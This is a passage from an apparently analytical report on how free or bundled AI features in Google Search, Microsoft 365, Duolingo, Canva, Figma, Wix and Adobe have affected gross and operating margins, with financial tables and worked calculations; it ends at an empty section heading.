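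However, a full answer gives people less reason to click on anything. According to Similarweb, people click on ChatGPT's ads less than a tenth as often as on Google's search ads. AI Mode is closer to ChatGPT than to a page of links. If its ads get click rates similar to ChatGPT's, each click would have to bring in far more revenue to make up the difference.

The new ads in ten countries are better evidence of Google's intentions than an October 30 post that briefly suggested it was retreating from AI Mode. One user wrote that the AI Mode button had vanished from his browser, and several news sites repeated the claim. He still had AI Mode in other sessions, nobody else could reproduce the change, and Google often tests where it puts the button.

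### What Cloud's profits can hide

Google Cloud rents out computing and sells AI models and software to businesses. Its results were spectacular in the same quarter, and they made Alphabet's total look better than Search did:

| Operating profit | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Services | $33.5 billion | $39.2 billion | +$5.6 billion |
| Google Cloud | $3.6 billion | $11.1 billion | +$7.5 billion |
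| Everything else | −$5.9 billion | −$9.7 billion | −$3.8 billion |
| Alphabet | $31.2 billion | $40.6 billion | +$9.3 billion |

Alphabet's operating profit rose 30%. Cloud contributed more to the increase than Services did, though Services has three times the revenue. Without the fines, Services' profit would have risen by only about $3 billion. Cloud's profit grew enough that Services' profit could have fallen by $3.7 billion, or 11%, without lowering Alphabet's total.

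Alphabet's overall operating margin is an unreliable guide to how Search is doing, because it also depends on Cloud. Cloud keeps 36% of its revenue as operating profit, up from 24% a year earlier but still less than Services. Its revenue doubled in a year to $30.7 billion, and its share of Alphabet's sales rose from 15% to 24%. When a lower-margin business grows faster than the rest, the overall margin falls even if neither business becomes less profitable, an effect called a **mix shift**. If both segments had kept their margins of a year earlier, without the fine, Cloud's growth alone would have cut their combined margin from 39.7% to about 38%. It was actually 39.6%, because Cloud's own margin improved so much.

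The "everything else" row includes Waymo, the self-driving car business, and the cost of developing Google's general AI models, which Alphabet does not charge to Services. For the Gemini model that writes answers in Search, Services therefore mainly records the cost of running it. This is reasonable accounting, since Cloud customers use the same models, but it makes AI in Search look cheaper than it would if Alphabet charged Search for its share of the training.

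Services' results can hide weakness in Search in the same way, because Search brings in only about two thirds of Services' revenue. Alphabet (2026) reported that YouTube's advertising revenue grew 13% in the second quarter of 2026, and that revenue from subscriptions, platforms and devices grew 15%. Google's ad business on other companies' websites and apps is shrinking, and it showed 14% fewer ads in the third quarter. AI answers that save people a visit to a website may be one cause. Google passes most of the revenue from these ads on to the sites, so losing it raises Services' margin.

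### Capital spending and negative free cash flow

Critics of Google's AI spending often point to its cash flow. In the third quarter, Alphabet's operations produced $42.3 billion in cash, and the company spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment, more than twice as much as a year earlier. Its free cash flow, the difference between the two, was −$9.1 billion, negative for the second quarter in a row, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of shares in the quarter and bought back no stock.

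Search caused only part of the increase in capital spending, and the size of that part is unknown because Alphabet doesn't divide the spending by product. The same data centres train Gemini, run YouTube and serve Cloud's customers, who had signed contracts for $567.7 billion of future revenue by the end of September. Cloud's revenue grew by $15.6 billion in the year and Search's by $6.8 billion. A company that built only for Search would not need to double its capital spending.

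Capital spending was not the only reason that free cash flow turned negative. Inventory, tax payments, unpaid customer bills and similar items absorbed $17.4 billion in the quarter, after adding $3.8 billion a year earlier. If they had had no net effect, free cash flow would have been positive, at about $8 billion. Inventory grew from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion. Alphabet does not explain the increase, but it has started selling its own AI chips as complete systems, which would have to pass through inventory and are unrelated to free use of Search.

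Net income is an even worse guide. It fell 24%, to $26.5 billion, mainly because Alphabet lost $8.7 billion on its shareholdings in other companies, after gaining $10.7 billion on them a year earlier.

Capital spending will affect the margin on Search later, through depreciation. Alphabet's depreciation rose 49% from a year earlier to $8.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or from 5.5% of revenue to 6.6%. Alphabet spent $132 billion on property and equipment in the first nine months of 2026 and plans to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion by the end of the year. In the first quarter, about 60% of its spending on technical infrastructure went on servers. If that share held through September, the servers bought in those nine months will add about $3.3 billion a quarter to depreciation for six years, some of which is already in the third-quarter figure.

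If Services bore half of the $3.3 billion, its operating margin would fall by about 1.7 points at current revenue, twice the third-quarter decline excluding the fines. The expense would come from servers Alphabet has already bought, whatever happens to the price of an AI answer. Search revenue growth of 17% or 19% would easily absorb it. Growth of 12%, with other costs rising just as fast, would leave less room.

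## What has bundling AI into office suites done to margins?

Most people who use AI in an office suite already pay for the suite, whereas advertisers pay for the AI answers in Google Search. Microsoft and Google put AI into their suites in January 2025 and raised some prices at the same time. Microsoft's accounts are more useful for judging the effect on margins, because until mid-2026 they showed a separate cost of revenue for the part of the company that sells Office.

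### The bundles and their prices

Microsoft first sold AI in Microsoft 365, its subscription for Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook, as an extra. Since November 2023, business customers have been able to add a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence to their ordinary plan for $30 per user per month. The licence puts the assistant inside the Office programs and lets it draw on the company's own emails, files and meetings. In December 2025, Microsoft added a $21 version for firms with fewer than 300 users.

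On January 15, 2025, Microsoft introduced Copilot Chat, which business customers can use at no extra charge. It answers questions using the web and files the user uploads. That September, Microsoft put it in a side panel in Word, Excel and the other Office programs.

The day after launching Copilot Chat, Microsoft added Copilot to its two main consumer plans, Personal and Family, and raised the American price of each by $3 a month. It was the first increase since the plans went on sale in 2013. Subscribers got 60 AI credits a month, and a typical request used one. On the Family plan, only the subscription owner could use them. Existing subscribers could move to a "Classic" plan without Copilot at the old price.

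| Plan, US price per month | Before January 2025 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Personal | $6.99 | $9.99 with Copilot |
| Microsoft 365 Family | $9.99 | $12.99 with Copilot |
| Google Workspace Business Standard, per user | $12, or $32 with Gemini | $14 with Gemini |

In October 2025 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission sued Microsoft over how it had told customers about the change. The yearly price of Personal had risen 45%, from A$109 to A$159, and the price of Family 29%, from A$139 to A$179. The regulator alleged that Microsoft told about 2.7 million subscribers to accept Copilot and the higher price or cancel, and showed them the Classic plan only if they began to cancel. Microsoft apologised the next month and offered refunds to Australians who switched to Classic.

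If many subscribers would have turned down Copilot at the higher price had they known about a cheaper plan, some of the extra revenue came from their not knowing, so the total overstates what the AI was worth to them.

Google added its Gemini assistant to the business and enterprise plans of Workspace, its office suite, on January 15, 2025. It had been selling Gemini as an add-on for $20 per user per month. On the Business Standard plan, customers who had the add-on now paid $18 less per user, and everyone else paid $2 more. Ignoring cancellations, the change raised revenue if fewer than one user in ten had the add-on. At half a cent a task, the extra $2 covers 400 tasks per user each month.

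Google does not publish a margin for Workspace. It reports Workspace's results as part of Google Cloud, which also sells many other services, so that segment's rising margin is weak evidence about Workspace's own margin.

### Microsoft's margins since 2023

The figure investors quote most is the gross margin of "Microsoft Cloud", a group of products that spans several divisions. The group includes Azure, which rents out computing, the business version of Microsoft 365, the commercial part of LinkedIn, and Dynamics 365, a set of sales and accounting programs. Under the definition in Microsoft's 2026 annual filing (its financial year ends on June 30), the group excludes the consumer plans, so the $3 price rise does not affect its margin.

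| Period | Microsoft Cloud gross margin | Company gross margin | Company operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to June 2023 | 72% | 68.9% | 41.8% |
| Year to June 2024 | 71% | 69.8% | 44.6% |
| Year to June 2025 | 69% | 68.8% | 45.6% |
| Year to June 2026 | 66% | 67.9% | 46.8% |
| Quarter to September 2025 | 68% | 69.0% | 48.9% |
| Quarter to September 2026 | 66% | 67.8% | 49.8% |

The cloud margin has fallen every year since 2023, and the operating margin has risen every year. (The longer server life that Microsoft adopted in July 2022 helped the 2023 cloud figure.)

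Microsoft's revenue grew 19% to $92.3 billion in the quarter to September 2026, according to its *FY27 Q1* results. Cost of revenue grew faster, by about 24%, which lowered gross margin by 1.2 points. Gross profit still rose by roughly $9 billion because revenue was so much higher. Operating expenses grew only 6%, falling from 20% of revenue to 18%, which more than offset the decline in gross margin.

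Those operating expenses include some of the cost of Copilot. Microsoft said they rose in the year to June 2026 partly because of computing for research and higher advertising spending on Copilot.

The gap between gross and operating margin may not widen much further. In the *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), chief financial officer Amy Hood forecast that costs would grow 26% to 27% and revenue 18% to 19% in the quarter to December 2026. That implies a gross margin of about 66%, down from 68% a year earlier. She also expected operating margin to fall slightly, though the forecast includes the cost of a voluntary exit offer to employees.

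### How Microsoft's explanation changed

In October 2025, Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q1* attributed the lower cloud margin to building AI infrastructure and to growing use of AI features in its products. It listed efficiency gains in Azure and the business version of Microsoft 365 as a partial offset. Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q2* and *Earnings Release FY26 Q3* attributed the decline in the company-wide gross margin to the same two causes.

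By July 2026 a new cause came first:

| Quarter to | Cloud gross margin | Causes of the decline, in Microsoft's order |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 68% | AI infrastructure, use of AI features |
| March 2026 | 66% | Investment in AI |
| June 2026 | 65% | Sales mix shifting to Azure, AI infrastructure, use of AI products |
| September 2026 | 66% | Sales mix shifting to Azure |

In October 2026, Hood said that better margins on individual products, mainly in Azure, had offset part of the shift. She did not mention the use of AI features as a cause.

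The change in Microsoft's explanation may mean less than it seems to, because "AI infrastructure" and "mix shift to Azure" overlap. Azure's margin is low partly because it uses so many expensive AI servers. But the 2025 explanation included servers that answered questions inside Microsoft's own products, while the 2026 explanation is mainly about servers that Microsoft rents to other companies, which pay for each use.

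### How a margin can fall when no business gets worse

A firm with two businesses might have $60 of revenue at a gross margin of 80% from the first and $40 at 50% from the second. Its gross profit would be $48 plus $20, or $68 on revenue of $100, for an overall gross margin of 68%.

A year later the first business has grown to $65 and the second to $60, with the same margins as before. Gross profit is now $52 plus $30, or $82 on revenue of $125. The firm's margin has dropped to 65.6%, although neither business's margin fell and gross profit rose by $14. If the second business's margin had improved from 50% to 52%, the firm's margin would have been 66.6%. This is the pattern Hood described, in which a shift towards Azure lowered the overall margin and better Azure margins partly offset the drop.

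A free AI feature could also produce the same 65.6% margin. If neither business grows and the feature cuts the first one's margin from 80% to 76%, gross profit is $45.60 plus $20, or $65.60 on revenue of $100. In this case gross profit has fallen by $2.40 instead of rising by $14. Readers can tell the two cases apart only if they have separate figures for each business.

### Azure's part in the decline

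Microsoft did publish figures for its separate businesses through June 2026. It had three segments, and their gross margins can be worked out from the revenue and cost of revenue in the annual filing:

| Segment | Revenue growth, year to June 2026 | Gross margin, 2025 | Gross margin, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity and Business Processes (Microsoft 365, LinkedIn, Dynamics) | 16% | 81.4% | 82.1% |
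| Intelligent Cloud (Azure, server software) | 30% | 62.2% | 58.0% |
| More Personal Computing (Windows, Xbox, search ads) | −1% | 53.8% | 56.6% |
| Whole company | 18% | 68.8% | 67.9% |

The whole decline happened inside Intelligent Cloud. If each segment had kept its 2025 margin, the company's margin would have been about 69.0%, slightly higher than the year before, because the segment with the lowest margin shrank. Within Intelligent Cloud, the shift in sales toward Azure lowered the margin, as Azure grew 41% while sales of software for customers' own servers grew 1%.

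Microsoft does not publish Azure's margin. Azure brings in about three quarters of the segment's revenue. If the rest, mostly server licences and support, had an 80% margin, Azure's margin would be about 51%.

That is enough for a rough test of the October explanation. Techzine's *Microsoft will start disclosing Azure revenue* gives Azure's revenue for the quarter to June 2026 as $29.4 billion, up 42%, which raised its share of Microsoft Cloud from about 44% to 50% in a year. If Azure's margin is 50% and the margin on the rest of Microsoft Cloud is 82%, the overall margin would have been 67.8% in June 2025, close to the reported 68%. A year later, the same two margins give 66.1%, while Microsoft reported 65%. On these assumptions, the shift to Azure explains nearly two points of the three-point fall, and about one point came from products becoming less profitable.

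In the year to September 2026, Azure grew 48% and the whole group 30%. If Azure began that year with 45% of the group's revenue, it ended with 51%, and at the same margins the group's margin would have fallen from 67.6% to 65.6%. Microsoft reported 66%. The 0.4-point difference is in the direction Hood described, though rounding alone could produce it.

Much of Azure's growth is unrelated to free features in Office. Techzine reports that the brokerage Stifel estimated OpenAI accounted for about half of that growth in the year to June 2026, and an analyst on the October call put OpenAI at 11% of Microsoft's revenue. Some of that revenue is presumably what OpenAI pays for the computing behind free ChatGPT. These sales lower Microsoft's margin percentage because renting out servers is less profitable than selling Word.

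### The office business on its own

The Microsoft 365 segment's gross margin rose in the year to June 2026. Its cost of revenue grew by $2.6 billion, or 12%, which Microsoft attributed to AI infrastructure for Copilot, but its revenue grew by $19.2 billion. Gross profit was therefore 86% of the added revenue, compared with 81% of all revenue the year before.

That is strong evidence that bundled AI did not reduce the margin much, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect. The $2.6 billion is a net figure, so if Microsoft also found cheaper ways to run email and file storage, as it says it did, its AI costs may have grown by more than that. Exchange rates also added two points to the segment's revenue growth and three points to its gross profit growth. Without that boost, the margin would have been about the same as in 2025.

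Costs reported in Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q1* imply that the segment's gross margin rose from 81.3% in the September 2024 quarter to 82.7% a year later. Hood said on the October 2025 earnings call that efficiency gains had outweighed AI costs, including "the impact of growing usage in M365 Copilot Chat" (Microsoft, 2025). This is the clearest sign of a free AI feature's cost in Microsoft's accounts. Tens of millions of people were using the free chat by then, and the number was growing 50% a quarter.

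The segment's margin then rose only slightly in the quarter to March 2026, when Microsoft (2026) reported 13% growth in both revenue and gross profit at constant exchange rates. It fell slightly in the quarter to June, which Hood attributed to greater use of Microsoft 365 Copilot. By her figures, revenue and gross profit both grew 14%, so the fall can't have been more than a point or so.

Hood did not separate free use from paid use, and paid use was growing fast. After a slow start (Herrera 2026, *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*), Copilot licences rose from more than 20 million in April to more than 30 million in July. At the list price of $30 a month, 30 million licences would bring in $10.8 billion a year. Large customers presumably pay less, but even half that revenue would be about twice the segment's entire increase in cost of revenue.

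Microsoft now serves Copilot far more cheaply than it did, which is a large part of the answer. Microsoft (2026) said in July that the same infrastructure could handle four times as much Copilot work as at the start of the year, and it reported a further gain of more than 50% in the following quarter. The total gain is about sixfold. Daily users rose more than fivefold in the year to September 2026, and conversations per user nearly doubled in the year to June, so the number of conversations may have grown about tenfold. If the work per conversation stayed the same, the computing bill would have risen by only about two thirds. The periods don't match exactly, and conversations probably got longer as Microsoft moved users to agents, so this is only a rough guess.

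GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for programmers, reduced margins more visibly. In both April and July 2026, Microsoft named its growing use as a reason for the lower margin in Intelligent Cloud. Subscribers paid a flat monthly price until Microsoft began charging by use in June, and the margin improved within the same quarter. A flat price attracts heavy users, such as programmers who run agents all day, and they cost much more to serve than people who ask for meeting summaries.

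Microsoft stopped reporting separate figures for its office business in the quarter to September 2026, when it replaced its three segments with two. Microsoft 365 for business is now grouped with Azure in "Agents and Infra". That segment's operating margin fell slightly, to 53%, which Hood again attributed to the shift to Azure. Outsiders can no longer check whether the office business's small margin decline in the spring continued.

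### What the free chat could cost

Microsoft doesn't publish the cost of bundled AI, but its size can be guessed. In January 2026 the company said that it had more than 450 million paid business seats, so around 420 million have no Copilot licence. Suppose that 100 million of those people use the free chat for 50 requests a month. At different serving costs, the yearly bill would be:

| Serving cost per request | Cost per year | Share of the segment's $140 billion revenue |
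|---|---|---|
| A twentieth of a cent | $30 million | 0.02% |
| Half a cent | $300 million | 0.2% |
| Five cents | $3 billion | 2.1% |

Free chat would visibly lower the segment's margin only if each request cost five cents. Long reasoning or agent requests could cost that much, but Microsoft mostly reserves those for licence holders or charges for them by use. At half a cent a request, the effect of free chat would be too small to notice.

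The reason is the revenue behind the feature. The example firm that lost nine points of gross margin had revenue of 40 cents per user a month, because 96% of its users paid nothing. Everyone who uses Copilot Chat at work has an employer that pays for a plan. In December 2025, Microsoft announced that it would raise the price of many of those plans from July 2026, including E3, a common plan for large companies, from $36 to $39 per user a month. The extra $3 would pay for 600 requests at half a cent each.

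### Price and subscribers in the consumer plans

The consumer plans show most directly what customers paid for bundled AI. Year-over-year growth in consumer Microsoft 365 revenue was 6% to 10% through the quarter ending March 2025, according to Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q1*. Growth rose to 20% in the next quarter and kept rising as people on yearly plans renewed at the new price. It peaked at 33% in the quarter ending March 2026, according to Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q4*.

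Few of the extra dollars came from new subscribers:

| Quarter to | Revenue growth | Subscriber growth | Implied growth in revenue per subscriber |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 26% | 7% | 18% |
| March 2026 | 33% | 7% | 24% |
| June 2026 | 24% | 7% | 16% |
| September 2026 | 17% | Not given | 9%, if subscribers grew 7% again |

Exchange rates added about four points to revenue growth in the March quarter and less in the others. By September 2026, most subscribers had been paying the higher price for at least a year, so the increase was adding less to year-over-year growth. Hood expects growth in the low teens next.

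Over the two years to September 2026, revenue grew about 47%. If subscribers grew 7% a year, revenue per subscriber rose about 29%, close to the 30% US list price increase for the Family plan and well below the 43% increase for Personal. Some customers will have moved to Classic, and others to Microsoft 365 Premium, which costs $19.99 a month and allows much more use of Copilot. Microsoft doesn't report how many chose Classic, which would be the best measure of how many subscribers did not want Copilot for an extra $3 a month.

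The higher price did not drive away large numbers of subscribers. Microsoft had more than 90 million in October 2025 and nearly 95 million in April 2026. Subscriber numbers had been growing about 10% a year before the increase, so the higher price may have reduced growth by a few percentage points, but growth was already slowing.

Consumer revenue from Microsoft 365, including one-off purchases of Office, rose by $1.8 billion in the year to June 2026. Subscriber growth of 7% would account for about $0.5 billion of that, leaving roughly $1.3 billion from higher prices and currency. If all 95 million subscribers used all 60 of their credits every month, which surely overstates usage, they would run 68 billion tasks a year. At half a cent each, those tasks would cost about $340 million, or a quarter of the $1.3 billion. The $1.3 billion would cover a serving cost of up to 1.9 cents a task.

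The consumer bundle almost certainly raised gross profit and probably raised the margin percentage too. If customers had received the AI at the old price, the same use would have cost up to $340 million a year with no new revenue to offset it.

This calculation could change, because Microsoft said in April that it was making Agent Mode, in which Copilot carries out a task in several steps, the default in the consumer plans. The 20-step agent priced earlier costs 1.2 cents on a small model with caching and about 38 cents on one of Google's most expensive models. If one credit bought such a task, the small model's cost would fit within the 1.9 cents, but the expensive model's would be about 20 times that amount. The price rise raised revenue per subscriber once, while the cost will keep changing with the model Microsoft uses.

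## What happened to apps that do not own a cloud?

Google and Microsoft answer AI requests on their own servers, so they record much of the cost over several years as depreciation. Smaller software firms mostly rent computing or buy tokens from a model company, and they record the cost when they use it. They also have no cloud business like Azure or Google Cloud to affect their overall margin. Their gross margins therefore reflect the cost of AI features sooner, although each firm can limit the features once it sees the bill.

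### Duolingo kept its most expensive feature for subscribers

Duolingo's most expensive AI feature is Video Call, which lets learners practise speaking with an AI character. Each call initially cost about 30 cents, according to chief executive Luis von Ahn in The Motley Fool's *Duolingo (DUOL) Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). At that rate, a subscriber who called once a day would cost Duolingo about $9 a month in computing. Duolingo therefore offered Video Call only in Max, its most expensive plan.

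By August 2026 a Video Call cost Duolingo less than one cent, mainly because the company had moved to open-source models. Von Ahn argued that beginners do not need the smartest models, since someone who knows 100 words of a language will probably talk about something like frying eggs. The cost of a call fell at least 30-fold in the roughly two years after Video Call launched in September 2024. That is more than fivefold a year, in line with Epoch AI's rough estimate of a 5-fold to 10-fold annual fall.

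Because of the lower cost, Duolingo began adding Video Call to Super, its cheaper paid plan, where it can reach about ten times as many people as in Max, according to *What Duolingo (DUOL) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Sanders, 2026). Duolingo first tested the change on some users and found that it was good for revenue. It is now closing Max and moving individual Max subscribers to a Super family plan at the same price.

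Duolingo still doesn't offer Video Call to free users. When an analyst asked in August whether another 90% cut in cost would make that possible, von Ahn agreed that cost was an obstacle. But he said Video Call is also one of the main reasons people subscribe, and if it were free, Duolingo would have to find something else to sell them.

Cost alone is a good reason for caution. Duolingo had 58.7 million daily users and 12.7 million subscribers in the second quarter of 2026, so at least 46 million daily users did not subscribe. If each made ten calls a month at one cent, the bill would be $13.8 million a quarter, and gross margin would fall from 72.6% to 68%. At the original 30 cents, the same calls would cost $414 million, more than Duolingo's revenue for the quarter.

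Duolingo gave free users several new ways to practise speaking in early 2026, according to the shareholder letter attached to its *Form 8-K* (2026). They can say their answers to most exercises instead of tapping words, answer flashcards aloud, and complete tasks by talking to the app's characters. These exercises are short and follow the course, so each one probably costs much less than an open conversation.

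Duolingo's free users also get lessons made with AI. The company published 20,500 course units in the first quarter of 2026, up from 1,800 a quarter in 2024. A lesson generated once can go to any number of learners with no further inference, so copying it costs as little as copying ordinary software. Duolingo estimates that its internal use of AI costs around $10 million, or about seven cents for each of its 140.6 million monthly users. A free user can therefore benefit a good deal from AI without adding much to the cost of revenue.

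Firms can also give paid features away through trials. Duolingo is replacing most of its seven-day free trials of the paid plan with one-month trials, and von Ahn said that more people accept them and more end up paying. If the trial includes Video Call, a person who calls every day for a month costs Duolingo less than 30 cents. The same use would have cost up to $9 when the feature was new.

### What Duolingo's accounts show

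Duolingo records the AI costs of serving learners in cost of revenue. Its gross margin has moved in both directions:

| Quarter | Gross margin | A year earlier | Duolingo's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 72.5% | 72.9% | Higher generative AI and hosting costs |
| Q1 2026 | 73.0% | 71.1% | Lower AI cost per use |
| Q2 2026 | 72.6% | 72.4% | Slower expansion of AI features, and AI savings |
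| Q3 2026 (forecast in August) | 71.0% | 72.5% | AI features reaching more users |
| Q4 2026 (forecast in August) | About 70% | Not given | AI features reaching more users |

The 2025 explanation comes from Duolingo (2025). The second-quarter figures and the forecasts for the rest of the year come from Duolingo's *Shareholder letter Q2 2026* (2026) and the accompanying call.

Duolingo's gross margin has so far been higher than the company forecast. In May, it expected 71.0% for the second quarter and about 69% by the end of the year. The second-quarter margin was 72.6%, and in August the company raised its year-end forecast to about 70%. The second-quarter margin was higher partly because Duolingo had been expanding Video Call and similar features at what it called a measured pace, and many subscribers did not have Video Call yet.

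Duolingo's chief financial officer, Gillian Munson, said that AI accounts for tens of millions of dollars of the company's cost of revenue each year. Based on the August forecast, total cost of revenue should be about $340 million in 2026. If AI made up $50 million of that, it would be 15% of the total and would lower gross margin by about four points. This explains why a large fall in the cost of a call changed the margin by only a point or two.

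In the third quarter Duolingo's revenue rose 13.7% to $309 million, and Sanders reports that profitability beat the company's expectations. But operating margin fell to 7.8% from 12.9% a year earlier, according to FinancialContent's *Duolingo’s (NASDAQ:DUOL) Q3 2026 sales beat estimates, stock jumps 11.1%* (2026).

AI was not the main cause of that fall. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Duolingo Q3 2026* (2026) reports that the quarter included $11.4 million set aside for staff bonuses and a $1.6 million write-down of software. Without them, the operating margin would have been about 12%. The bonuses depend on how fast the number of daily users grows in the fourth quarter, so they are an expense of pursuing free users, not of inference.

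The same thing happened in the second quarter, when gross margin rose 0.2 points while adjusted EBITDA (profit before interest, tax, depreciation, share-based pay and some other items) fell from 31.2% of revenue to 25.9%. Subscription Insider reports that research spending rose 25% to $92.2 million and sales and marketing spending rose 35% to $40 million. Together they rose by about $29 million, which used up most of the $34 million increase in gross profit.

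Duolingo's free users have affected its revenue more than its costs. Daily users rose 29% in the third quarter, more than twice as fast as revenue, so revenue per daily user fell by about 12%. Duolingo chose this at the start of the year, when it stopped adding restrictions to the free version that raised revenue but drove people away. It expects new users to take time, sometimes years, to start paying. If they never do, revenue will grow slowly, though gross margin may still look healthy.

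### Canva limited the supply

Canva makes design software for people who are not designers, and most of its more than 200 million users pay nothing. Its chief operating officer, Cliff Obrecht, has said free users were very cheap to serve before AI. In April 2026 Canva launched Canva AI 2.0, a set of agents that build a design from a conversation and can connect to other apps such as Gmail and Slack. The Information called the AI tools the biggest product launch in the company's 13 years.

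The tools were more popular than Canva had planned for. Chief executive Melanie Perkins told Osmonbekov that the company slowed the release while it rebuilt the software and reduced the cost of each task. In August Canva cut its forecast of revenue growth for the year from 30% to 20%.

Perkins said that the cost per task had fallen by nearly 90% since April, and that people using the new version were making three times as many designs as they did with the previous one. The two figures have different starting points, so they can't be multiplied to show that the bill has fallen by 70%. The 90% fall is measured from the launch of the new version, whereas the tripling is measured against the old version, which was not built around agents and was probably much cheaper per task.

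The 20-step agent priced earlier cost 26 times as much as a single answer. If a task in the new Canva began at 26 times the cost of one in the old version and then fell by 90%, it would cost 2.6 times as much as the old one. With three times as many designs, the bill per user would be nearly eight times what it was before the launch. Canva has not published the starting cost, so the true multiple could be far from eight, but the bill could have risen despite a 90% fall in the cost per task.

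The speed at which Canva's cost fell also suggests that its first version was wasteful. Duolingo took about two years to cut the cost of a call 30-fold, largely by changing models. Canva cut its cost almost tenfold in four months, much faster than the price of AI has been falling, so most of the saving must have come from its own engineering.

Canva is a private company and does not publish a gross margin, so the only visible effect on its finances is the lower growth forecast. Slower growth can reduce gross profit as much as a lower margin does, so a firm that rations a feature can give up profit even if its margin is unchanged. Suppose a firm had revenue of $100 last year and a gross margin of 80%. Its gross profit this year would be $104 with 30% growth and $96 with 20% growth. If revenue grew 30%, the margin would have to fall to about 74% to reduce gross profit by the same $8.

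Cost may not explain the whole cut in the forecast. The Information reports that more Canva users had turned to ChatGPT in recent months, after OpenAI released an image model in April that was better at posters and similar designs. Canva would lose some growth to a rival like that even if its own AI cost nothing. Canva also had a reason to protect its profits because it was aiming to go public in 2027.

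In September, Gordon (2026) wrote in *Canva's productivity push is starting to gain traction* that Canva was still struggling to keep its AI costs manageable.

### Figma let its margin fall

Figma makes software that teams use to design websites and apps, and many businesses pay for it. Its new AI features need a lot of computing. They include an assistant for designers and tools that turn a written description into a working prototype or web application. An application takes a lot of code, so one request can use many more tokens than summarizing an email.

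Figma's gross margin fell over the past year from its historical level above 90% to the mid-80s, according to KSL's *Figma CFO says design platform willing to put margins on the line* (a Reuters report of October 2026). The drop was partly because of unpaid use of products still in testing. Figma has since started charging for AI by usage, through AI credits.

This is the clearest fall in gross margin among these firms, but Figma's gross profit still rose. Take 91% and 85% as the margins before and after, and the 43% revenue growth that Figma reported for the third quarter of 2026:

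| | A year earlier | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $143 |
| Cost of revenue | $9 | $21.50 |
| Gross profit | $91 | $121.50 |

Cost of revenue more than doubled on these assumptions, and gross profit grew by a third. Gross profit would have shrunk only if the margin had fallen below 64%.

Figma's chief financial officer, Praveer Melwani, defended the lower margin in the Reuters interview. He said he did not know whether it would return to the low 90s and was not focused on that. He argued that Figma could reach many more customers by accepting a lower margin and could raise prices later. He added that what is good for Figma may not always be what investors want.

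His first point depends on how much of Figma's growth came from AI. At a 91% margin, revenue of about $134 would have produced the same gross profit as $143 at 85%. So the AI features have more than covered the cost of delivering them if revenue would have grown by less than 34% without them. That seems likely, since Reuters credits the features with helping to drive the surge in revenue, and Figma sees AI as a defence against design tools from OpenAI and Anthropic. But only Figma could test this, and the calculation leaves out the cost of the research that went into the features.

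The second point, about prices, is weaker. Figma now spends about $15 to deliver $100 of revenue. To return to a 91% margin through higher prices alone, it would have to charge about 67% more without losing any customers. Cutting delivery costs by 40% would also restore the margin. AI costs have fallen much faster than that elsewhere, so cheaper models are a more realistic way back to the old margin than higher prices. A price increase of only about 6% could still restore the lost profit in dollars.

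Melwani acted on this argument three weeks later. When Figma reported third-quarter results on November 4, it gave customers more AI credits for the same price, and he told CNBC that wider access might reduce revenue in the short term, according to EconoTimes' *Figma Expands AI Credits at Current Prices* (2026). At customers that spend more than $10,000, the number of people using AI credits each week had grown almost 50% in the quarter. The share of the work done by Figma's own model had also doubled.

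Figma's adjusted operating margin was 12%, about twice what analysts had forecast, and the company predicted 33% revenue growth for the fourth quarter, compared with the 28% analysts expected. Its shares still fell 7% in after-hours trading. They had already lost about 41% in 2026, partly because investors feared that AI models would replace Figma's product.

Duolingo's shares rose 11% the evening before, after it also reported giving customers more AI for their money. Investors may have reacted differently to the two companies because Duolingo had already cut the cost of the feature and tested its effect on revenue, while Figma warned that revenue could suffer. One evening's trading is weak evidence for this, since investors were also reacting to Duolingo's fast user growth and Figma's slowing sales.

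Osmonbekov presents a fall in Figma's free cash flow, from 27% of revenue in the first quarter of 2026 to 14% in the second, as a sign of AI costs. Gross margin is better evidence because cash flow moves with the timing of payments, as it did at Alphabet. The 13-point fall in three months is also about twice as large as the fall in gross margin over a whole year, so AI costs in cost of revenue can explain only part of it.

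### Wix's app builder and Adobe's unchanged margin

Wix, which sells tools for building websites, owns Base44, an AI service that turns a written description into a working app. Like Figma's prototype tool, Base44 writes long pieces of code, but in its case the AI is almost the whole product. Base44's gross margin reportedly rose from almost zero to about 60% in half a year after Wix built its own model for it.

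If prices did not change, moving from a 0% to a 60% gross margin means Wix cut the cost of delivering each dollar of revenue from about a dollar to 40 cents. This is a smaller reduction than Canva or Duolingo reported for a single task. Part of the gain could also have come from higher prices or a smaller share of people trying the service without paying, rather than from the new model.

A 60% margin is respectable for an AI product but below the software norm, so a fast-growing Base44 could lower Wix's overall margin by becoming a larger share of its revenue, as Azure does at Microsoft.

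Adobe sells AI features for images, documents and video to very many customers, yet its gross margin stayed at 89% in the year to May 2026.

Size explains part of this. Adobe's quarterly revenue is around $6.5 billion, so its costs would have to rise by $65 million to lower its gross margin by one point. At half a cent a task, that would pay for 13 billion AI tasks in a quarter. At Duolingo, one point of margin is only about $3 million a quarter, so an extra AI bill of $10 million would lower its gross margin by more than three points. The same bill would lower Adobe's by about 0.15 points.

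Adobe also earns nearly all its revenue from subscriptions, and it has its own image models, called Firefly, so it does not have to pay another company for every picture. AI may have caused some of the 12% rise in its cost of revenue, but its margin held steady because revenue grew too.

### What the investors' surveys add

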